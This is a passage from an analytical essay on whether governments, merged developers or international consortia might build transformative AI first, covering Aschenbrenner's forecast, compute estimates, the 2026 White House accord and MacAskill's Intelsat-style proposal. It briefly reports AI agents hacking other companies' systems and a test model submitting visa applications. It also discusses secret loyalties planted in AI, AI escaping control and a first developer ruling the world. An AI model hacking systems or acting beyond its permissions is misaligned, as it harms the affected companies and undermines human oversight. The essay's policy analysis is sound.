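A follower has its best chance under Karnofsky's definition, which counts as transformative whatever AI brings about the transition. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models solved reliably and found that, at the developers' advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A model that arrives half a year later but costs a fortieth as much, and that anyone can download, might spread through the economy faster than the model it follows. American firms also offer cheap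 models. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, but never by much more than half.

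## Plans for a US government AGI project and what Washington has done

Competition with China is one of the main reasons some Americans want their government to take charge of AGI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that it would do so in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the essay "IV. The Project", he predicted that the mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

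### Why Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to respond to AI as it had to Covid. In late February 2020, hardly anyone in authority took the exponential growth in cases seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected each year's AI models to be more startling than the last, until scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was close. An AI that hacked critical systems by itself, or helped a novice make a biological weapon, might then frighten the government into acting.

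At that point, he thought, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Their companies could work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, so the researchers might not become government employees.

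Aschenbrenner gave several reasons, of which espionage was probably the most important. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the system. He doubted that a private company could keep out Chinese intelligence without help, because this would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year of research into how such a project might work, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

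The risk of espionage is a good reason for the government to help with security, but the government already imposes strict security on defence contractors without taking over their research. State control does not guarantee secrecy either, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project showed.

Aschenbrenner also argued that no company chief executive should command what would be the world's most powerful weapon. He said that courts, elections and a professional army had long kept the US government's weapons in check, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also thought competition would push companies to rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project could use part of its lead for safety work.

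Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but these are mostly reasons why a government *should* step in. They support a forecast only if one assumes that officials will come to agree with him in time. He partly conceded this, saying that he expected the government to be very late and clumsy and was not confident that it would run the project competently.

### The Commission's recommendation

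Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The first of the Commission's 32 recommendations in November 2024, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, meaning systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain.

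The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' orders its highest priority rating with suppliers. Despite the project's name, private companies would still have built the system, with the government as a very large customer. The Commission can only advise, and Congress has not funded such a programme.

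### How much compute could a national project gather?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known when they wrote. They were not predicting that such a project would happen.

Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. One starts from the Apollo programme, which at its peak took 0.8% of American GDP. The same share of GDP today is about $244 billion a year. If 80% of that goes on hardware, the project has $195 billion a year for chips. One dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 buys about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second, and Berg and Ho assume that this improves by 30% a year. Three years of spending would therefore buy 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²),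 or 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second. In practice, chips in a training run reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed, but using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the number of operations they can do per second. In 100 days, the project would complete about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The other method counts the chips that American companies would buy anyway. Berg and Ho project Nvidia's sales and get the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of around 3 × 10^29 operations. With the same 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic as before, that many chips would yield about 1.8 × 10^29, which is closer to their headline figure, though the difference hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

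Without a national project, Berg and Ho expected training runs of this size only around the end of the decade, so the project would bring them forward by about two years. About half of that gain would come from pooling the country's chips, which would need no extra money. They calculate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. That equals roughly a year of growth, since training compute had been growing about fourfold a year.

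Electricity supply would not necessarily delay the project. The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, and American companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation for 2027.

The estimate depends on strong political support and a steady supply of chips. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might persuade the government to start a project but would also cut off the supply of chips. They don't account for the effect of such huge orders on chip prices.

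Private spending has since overtaken the budget in their calculation. Three years at the Apollo share would cost about $732 billion, and the four largest technology companies planned to invest nearly that much in 2026 alone, though no single training run gets close to all of it. A government that started now would add more by making rival companies pool their resources than by spending money. It would also be too late for the estimate's schedule, which assumed three years of purchases before the end of 2027.

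### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and robotic laboratories into one platform. Researchers in fields such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology will use it to train AI models for their field and to run AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part.

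Under the Genesis Mission, the government builds mainly scientific tools. The mission doesn't merge the AI companies or assign a federal laboratory to train a general model that could compete with theirs. The order also couldn't provide new money, because only Congress can. One of the largest machines the department has announced, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so Solstice would have about 1% of the computing power in Berg and Ho's scenario.

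Even without AGI, AI-assisted research on the platform might transform energy or medicine enough to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But the general models would probably come from the companies, so the government would share the credit with them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to forcing a frontier developer to comply with its demands in February 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic was supplying the models to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fulfil them before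 others.

Anthropic refused. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic went to court.

Hegseth wanted control over how the military could use a finished model, not over what Anthropic trained next. The state was therefore still acting as a customer, although an unusually aggressive one. When Anthropic refused his terms, the government turned to other companies, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. A government with several suppliers has less need to take over any one of them. If a single company had been far ahead, Hegseth might have been less willing to give up its product.

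### Public shares in AI companies

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Since then, people have proposed public stakes in AI companies too, usually so that citizens would share in the profits. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026.

Such stakes would make the government a part-owner but would not necessarily give it control. The government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would be worth $125 billion at the company's target valuation, but the same people would still decide what to train. At Anthropic, where the founders keep a majority of most votes, even a much larger government stake would not bring control. But a shareholding gives officials more information about a company and makes further intervention easier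 to justify.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn 2026, the kind of scare Aschenbrenner expected had happened. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. It also reports that Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

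He responded with a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed at the White House in September. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking into others. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the agency that manages federal staff.

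The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. They also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules. The Pentagon's representative, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. One of the first cases before the task force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

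According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the 120 days are meant to end with recommendations on the federal role in regulating AI, which would be due in mid-February 2027. The resulting regulation could be quite light. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar industry body for stockbrokers.

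CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that task force members met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and agreed on next steps. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, and the companies aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

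If the companies keep to the accord, outsiders will learn more about frontier models than they do now. But each company hires its own auditor and faces no legal penalty under the accord for missing a deadline. The government is acting as a weak regulator, and nothing in these commitments moves it towards building or buying a superintelligence. The reporting system may matter most later, because officials who know early what each company's unreleased models can do would be in a much better position to intervene.

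### What Congress might do

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. If the ban applied only to companies, the government would be the only American organisation legally allowed to build it. If it also applied to federal agencies, it would rule out Aschenbrenner's project.

Members elected to Congress in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027, and any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump can veto a ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, so a ban is unlikely to become law while he opposes restrictions on AI. Congress has more power over a government project, because it could refuse to fund one.

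Some members are more interested in having the government help compete with China. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, and titled its first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". Federal money for such a model would make the government a funder of AI development, but open-weight models have so far trailed the most capable models.

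The table compares these plans and actions. The last column matters most for judging who will produce transformative AI first, because a state that doesn't choose what to train isn't really running the project.

| Plan or action | Role of the state | Would officials choose what a frontier company trains? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Builder, probably through contractors | Yes |
| The Commission's AGI programme | Customer | Partly, through contracts |
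| Genesis Mission | Builder of scientific tools, customer for general models | No |
| Pentagon's threat to Anthropic | Customer using compulsion | No, though it sought control over use |
| Public equity stakes | Part-owner | Not with a small or passive stake |
| September 2026 accord | Weak regulator | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinator, possibly a regulator later | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Regulator | It would forbid some training |

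### Why gradual control is likelier than a takeover

In soft nationalisation, the state gains control of companies step by step while the shareholders keep their ownership. This has many precedents. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work full-time at American nuclear plants. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, but private investors kept their shares. For AI, officials might begin by requiring companies to report large training runs and later require permission for them. They could also restrict who may buy a model, put government representatives on company boards, and eventually approve the choice of executives.

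People who expect this path argue that it would give the government most of what it wants with much less trouble, because each step is cheaper and easier to reverse than a takeover. Google's AI laboratory is also so closely tied to its search engine and cloud business that removing it would damage one of the world's largest companies. And American officials tend to credit competition between private companies for their country's lead, so they would be reluctant to end that competition.

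The law also favours small steps. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the government would have to pay fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment for any private property it took, and OpenAI's target valuation is about ten times what a modern Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year.

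The Defense Production Act avoids some of these problems. The government used it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and it would be well suited to getting chips and power equipment to a chosen project first. It is less clear that the government could use the act to compel a company to make something the company doesn't offer, such as a model retrained without its developer's limits. A company could fight such an order in court, and even a few months of delay is a long time at the recent pace of AI development.

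Altman has said he has long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, even though OpenAI would be among the companies to lose their independence in a takeover. He said this while answering questions on X after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and added that such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, opposes this kind of state control. He argues that it would slow innovation by removing competition, and that a government with a monopoly on powerful AI could be more dangerous than the companies it replaced. The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic lends some support to his second argument, since a company without independence could not have refused to allow mass surveillance. Aschenbrenner would reply that courts and elections restrain a president better than anything restrains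 a chief executive. That is reasonable for ordinary government, but a secret project would hide much of its work from voters and most judges. Thierer's argument about innovation is weaker against soft nationalisation, which can leave several companies competing.

A serious weakness of gradual control is that officials tend to tighten the rules after each incident, which may be too slow if AI begins to improve much faster. Aschenbrenner thought that regulators could not cope with a period in which the situation changed every week, and that it would call for something like a wartime command. But merging several companies under one command also takes time, so a government that waited for such a period would probably be too late to carry out either gradual control or a merger well.

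Events so far fit the gradual path much better than Aschenbrenner's. Most of what Washington did in 2026 was voluntary and barely counts even as soft nationalisation. AI systems hacked real companies that year, which he had named as a possible trigger, but no national project followed. His forecast has not failed yet, because it allows until 2028 for the project to begin, and the response to Covid also looked feeble until just before it became enormous.

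### Could a state run a laboratory without its staff?

A takeover might also fail because the researchers could leave. The government could seize chips and model files, but it can't force people to do research. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and he was back within days. In addition, many of the best researchers are foreign citizens who would have trouble getting security clearance.

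This obstacle would shrink if AI systems did most of the research. A state that held the models, code and data centres could then use the AI systems to develop their successors, with only a small staff to direct them. Aschenbrenner made a similar point in a footnote, arguing that by the time a chief executive could use superintelligence to seize power, AI would have replaced most of his employees, so he would not need their cooperation.

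The argument is sound for a laboratory that has already automated nearly everything, but no company has reached that point. Until one does, officials would depend on the people who know how the training systems work and which results to distrust. New managers who lost those people might not notice when something went wrong. A government could try to solve this by recruiting some of the staff in advance or placing its own experts inside the companies, which is another way gradual control could prepare for a takeover.

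If the state waited until automation made the staff unnecessary, it would take over a system that was close to being transformative AI, or already was. The company would then have been first, judged by who trained the system, even if the government controlled everything afterwards. To be first by that test, a state project would have to begin while human researchers are still needed and persuade enough of them to stay.

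## Proposals to merge developers into one Western or international project

A government could keep the researchers it needs by merging their companies, as Aschenbrenner expected, instead of starting its own laboratory. Other writers have since asked whether a merger would speed up development and who should control the result.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call development centralised if only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A government could centralise development by merging all the existing projects or by closing all but the leader, but strictly licensing several companies wouldn't count. "Western" mostly means American, because Davidson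 and Hadshar see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China.

### Racing at home and with China

Developers who fear losing a race tend to hurry. Davidson and Hadshar worry most about haste in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work is most valuable. A merger would remove domestic rivals, but teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Rivalry also has benefits, since competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much.

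The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down near the end without being overtaken, so a merger might make the race less intense if pooling compute sped up the American project. But China might respond by merging its own developers, by trying harder to steal American models, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A project founded to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

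### How much time a merger would save

Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate the speed-up from pooling compute, but it can be roughly calculated. Suppose three developers have equal amounts of compute, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year. Merging the developers triples the largest possible run. Without the merger, each would have reached that size after t years, where g^t = 3, so t = ln 3 / ln g. If g is 5, the speed-up is 1.10 / 1.61 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months. If g is 4, the value Berg and Ho used, it is about 9.5 months.

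This overstates the benefit, because developers' methods improve too. A comparison of GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3 implied that the compute needed for a given capability halves at least every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. With compute itself growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold. Tripling compute then equals ln 3 / ln 14 of a year's progress, or only 5 months.

The table shows how long three separate developers would take to catch up with a merged project, depending on how much the merger sets the project back. It uses the same growth rates and includes only effective compute.

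| Cost of merging | When a separate developer catches up |
|---|---|
| All progress stops for five months | After 5 months |
| Methods improve at half the usual speed | After 25 months |
| Progress stops for three months, then methods improve at half speed | After 13 months |
| Compute grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold | After almost 5 years |

Reorganisation could easily use up five months. The closest precedent is Google's merger of its two AI laboratories in April 2023. The combined laboratory produced its first Gemini model about eight months later. Those eight months are an upper limit on the delay, because training the model would have taken much of that time anyway. But Google already owned both laboratories. Merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would also mean settling who gets paid, who is in charge and whose software to use.

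Secrecy would be a lasting disadvantage. A project that wanted to resist foreign intelligence services might have to keep its staff in windowless rooms without their phones, restrict their travel and reject many foreign citizens. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research severely. Separate companies under the same rules would face these problems too, so only the secrecy that a merger would add counts against it.

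The effect of losing competition is harder to estimate. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought centralisation would slow progress massively, as in nuclear fusion. Many groups tried different reactor designs in the 1960s, but supporters of one design, the tokamak, then won most of the public money for decades. Others replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics, so centralisation may have been a result of the difficulty and not its cause. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence either way, because there was hardly any American bomb programme to merge before it. It did show that one project can fund several methods at once, and a merged AI project could likewise keep rival teams. But it would still lose the main advantage of a market, in which better-managed companies take customers and staff from badly managed ones.

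The commenter saw slower progress as a reason to merge, because it would leave more time for safety research. But slower progress is a disadvantage for a project that hopes to be first.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of a merger, such as letting researchers combine methods that each company has and the others don't know. If combining them doubled training efficiency, the initial gain would be sixfold, worth about 8 months. But real developers don't have equal compute. If the largest already had half of the total, merging would only double its biggest training run, worth about 3 months. The pooled chips would also be of different types and in different places, so the project might not be able to use them all in one run.

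Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so a five-month gain would extend the American lead to a year. If China merged three equal developers of its own, the lead would return to seven months. The extra months would matter most if they came just as AI systems began to speed up AI research, because the gap in capability would then widen.

### Protecting the model weights

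Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to better protect its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because there would be fewer security systems to break into and more government help. But it would also be a more attractive target. China might take the merger as proof that AGI was decisive and start serious attacks earlier, before the defences were ready. A very large project could even be more exposed than the companies it replaced, as in one example from the discussion, where three laboratories with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000.

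A critic of the post used invented numbers to show why several projects might be less secure than one. Suppose an attack on a single central project has a 50% chance of success. If there are three companies instead, the attackers must divide their effort, so each attack has only a 33% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three companies to be as safe as the single project, each attack's chance of success would have to be no more than about 21%.

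This assumes that the attacks are independent and that losing any of the three models would be equally harmful. If one company is well ahead, its security matters far more than the others'. One author also expected that the US government could strongly protect two to five projects against foreign states, in which case security is not a good reason to have only one.

### Why Davidson and Hadshar are against merging

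Their main objection is that a single project would have too much power. No rival would have the expertise to expose its misconduct, and competition would not force it to sell its best systems. It would also become very close to the government. With several companies, officials have to divide their attention, and each company keeps some independence. A small group inside a single project might find it easier to give the AI a secret loyalty (a hidden bias towards that group's interests) and then use the AI to seize control of the country.

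A government could try to prevent this with rules. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting the central project to pre-training and safety testing, while private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. Both ideas would help at the start, but a monopoly shares access only as long as somebody makes it, because it lacks the competition that forces companies to offer customers something or go out of business. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project once it became very powerful.

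They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but stress that nobody should be confident either way. They also think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think AI systems are to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) at under 10%. The best objection in the comments came from someone more worried about this, who argued that each new AGI project is another chance to produce a misaligned system. One such system could be disastrous, and a good system built a few months earlier might not be able to stop it, so the world should have as few AGI projects as possible.

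The commenter used 5% as an example of the risk per draw. If draws are independent, three projects have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one misaligned system, and six have a 26% chance. But companies train similar models on similar data and often copy each other's safety methods, so their failures are probably correlated. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none do, the risk stays at 5% however many projects there are. A single project would also draw more than once, because it would train a series of models.

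The reply was that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem. If one company found a reliable way to align its AI, or proved that the usual training methods produce dangerous systems, that discovery could change what all the others do. The critic doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors. A later reply, apparently from one of the authors, held that two projects would probably be better than one or six. That seems a sensible compromise, because most of the protection against a monopoly comes from having a second strong developer, while each additional one adds less protection and more haste.

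### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Davidson and Hadshar were mainly considering a project under one government. Three other designs would share ownership or influence more widely.

| Design | Who builds the AI? | Who decides? | Why join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract | Member states, with 52% of the votes for the US | Profits, chips and a vote |
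| Allied public–private partnership | A lead company and subcontractors | The US government, after consulting allies | Shared costs and access to chips and models |
| Open global investment | One or more private companies | Directors and shareholders, within the host government's rules | Profits and, for some investors, votes |

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Intelsat was an international organisation, set up in 1964, that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries owned shares in it and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to produce safe AI.

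The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country could shut them down remotely, and each country would hold only an encrypted part of the model weights, so no single government could take the model for itself.

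Under MacAskill's voting rules, the United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to decide ordinary business alone by simple majority. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or when to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority. The other founders would hold 15% between them, so all nine founders together would have 67%, just over the threshold.

A gap in the draft treaty could make American control much stronger. The treaty lets companies buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later investors, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would have 52/77, or 68%, of the votes and could make even major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan avoids this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the treaty text omits that rule.

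Members would have to forbid anyone outside the project to train a model using more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved it and inspectors checked that the model could not do much AI research. That limit is about 50 times the compute used for GPT-4. Berg and Ho's figures imply that the largest known training run in mid-2025 used about 4 × 10^26 operations, so at recent growth rates companies have probably passed the limit already. The project could raise the limit, but a treaty signed now would still interrupt work under way at the leading companies.

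The United States might agree because it would get money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips while keeping most of the control. Only one company, which is Dutch, makes the machines that print advanced chips, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. MacAskill admits such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed another country was about to develop superintelligence. The other members would join because they might otherwise have no influence. Countries that stayed out would also get a share of the profits if they kept to the rules.

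### An allied partnership

Belfield's design gives the allies less control. American officials would make the decisions, and allies could object or leave but would have no formal vote. He compares it with the American programme to develop the F-35 fighter, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries contribute money and parts.

Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and peacefulness, and second on security, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and the low one for feasibility matters most in predicting who will produce transformative AI first.

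Allies would bring chip factories, researchers and electricity, and they might build a rival project if Washington excluded them. Belfield noted that the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He thought the threat of a rival project was only moderately credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

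His argument about cost has weakened since 2024. He expected the largest chip clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thought would be a "betting the company" decision even for the richest firms. The four largest American technology companies now plan to spend that much in a single year without any government project. Firms that can raise so much money have less reason to give up their independence, although they might still want government help with electricity and security.

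### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that starts from the existing companies. Private companies develop AGI, and people all over the world can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. It might support one official AGI company, which would buy its competitors, or leave several to compete, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better.

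He argues that foreign investors would damage their investment if they sabotaged an American company, and would be less desperate to build a rival. Rich and powerful Americans who held shares would also resist nationalisation. To make the promise more credible, the company could keep some data centres abroad and give foreign governments electronic keys. The machines would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval.

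Bostrom also claims that this would be more equal than an American national project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would have a worldwide Gini of 0.96. For current share ownership, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the comparison covers wealth more than control. For example, Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would let many more people share in the profits, as Bostrom recommends, but the founders would keep control. Bostrom's own example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each.

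If the United States restricted exports of the best systems, foreign shareholders would still receive dividends, but these would not make up for lacking a military technology. Bostrom accepts that rival powers would probably continue their own projects, and claims only that his model would make them somewhat less anxious to win.

### A first developer as a world government

The choice of design would matter a great deal if the first AGI project came to rule the world. MacAskill and Hadshar explain how this could happen in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's board would be the obvious body to decide what instructions the first AGI follows, and it would then control the AGI and any more capable systems the AGI built. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without a fight and stop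 anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in practice, and would give up power only if it chose to.

The argument assumes that progress will be fast, continue for a long time and stay inside one project, and that the AI will obey the board. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule this out.

They think a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up in this position, because its government has an army and can take the company over. Yet they conclude that the possibility makes a government-led project more desirable, because a company's board was never meant to govern a country and its chief executive might therefore become a dictator. Any government intervention would probably be hasty and exclude the country's allies.

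This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the better arrangement depends on whether a world government can be avoided. Somebody who thinks one is likely whatever happens should want several democracies to share control of it. If it is avoidable, private developers under a stronger state look safer, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's case against merging. Hadshar co-wrote both papers, and the later one considers only what follows if the danger is real.

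If developers do merge into one project, MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies with a temporary constitution that members must renegotiate later. They would exclude authoritarian states from formal power, partly because they see expanding control from one ruler to a hundred million voters as a much bigger gain than expanding it from a hundred million to eight billion people. They would fix each country's votes in advance, because a country might otherwise gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Outsiders would need large benefits and believable guarantees of their independence, or they might attack the project before it was finished.

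By that standard, giving one country 52% is a serious weakness. If the American government became authoritarian, its partners could block some major decisions and switch off the data centres on their own soil, but they could switch off the half on American soil only if the remote switches still worked. Belfield's partnership gives allies even less protection, and open investment depends on courts and property rights that a superintelligent company might ignore.

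### Could one of these projects be first?

An international treaty project would probably come too late if transformative AI arrives this decade. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* dates the start of negotiations for Intelsat's permanent agreements to 1969 and their entry into force to 1973. Intelsat was already operating under an interim arrangement by then, and an AGI project could start the same way. But an AGI project would have to stop some of the world's most valuable firms from training their next models, whereas no company in the 1960s had a global satellite network to give up.

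Belfield's timetable is also slow. The partnership would first order chips and train one model as a pilot, then build a bigger cluster, and bring in the remaining private projects only in the fourth phase. He expects a decision on a new cluster every one to two years. If each of the first three phases took that long, the merger would come three to six years after governments began, and they have not begun yet. The US government's steps so far have left the companies separate.

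Open investment is much easier to adopt, because Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public and Anthropic has applied to. The version with several companies is roughly the current situation with better legal protection for investors. If one of those companies produced transformative AI first, however, that would be an ordinary corporate success, not the result of a merger. The single-company version faces the cost of buying a rival as valuable as OpenAI.

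A crisis could shorten all these timetables. MacAskill worked out his plan in detail so that leaders would have something to use if political opinion suddenly changed. Hastings-Woodhouse describes one quick method, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to direct most advanced chips to a single project. No other company could then do a frontier training run, even though the government had not taken any over. It is uncertain whether courts would allow this.

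Companies might also merge without a government's help. Two developers of equal size that were both seven weeks behind the leader would gain about three months by pooling their compute. They would overtake the leader if they could reorganise in less than about six weeks. That is very fast for a merger of that size, and competition authorities would probably take longer just to review it. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But when the lead changes every few weeks, each company can reasonably expect to be that project.

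## Human–machine teams in chess and in controlled experiments

Besides merging to gain more people and compute, a developer can try to get better results from the people and machines it already has. Chess has the longest public record of such attempts. By about 2005 computers could beat any human player, yet teams of people and computers went on competing against computers playing alone for more than a decade. Researchers have also run hundreds of controlled experiments on other tasks. On average, people did better with AI than without it, a result called augmentation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams on average did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so there was no synergy.

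### Two amateurs with three computers

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov wanted to see what people and computers could do as partners. He played a match against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in which each player had a PC running a chess program. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With the computers, they drew 3–3, because Kasparov's advantage had been in calculating tactics, which the computers now did for both players.

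The first big test of human–machine teams against computers alone came in 2005, when the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament in which players could get help from any computers, books or friends. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the tournament and entered two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine it was developing. Several grandmasters also took part, helped by engines (programs that calculate chess moves).

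An unknown entry called ZackS won the Freestyle tournament. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), it scored 6½ points from 8 games in the main tournament, a point more than anyone else. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that it then beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2½–1½ in the final. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers and four chess engines. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some grandmasters in the field were 1,000 points stronger. By the standard rating formula, an unaided player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

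Kasparov concluded that the way people work with their machines can matter more than how strong either is. Cramton and Stephen had directed their computers to look very deeply into particular positions. In his view, this made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' faster hardware.

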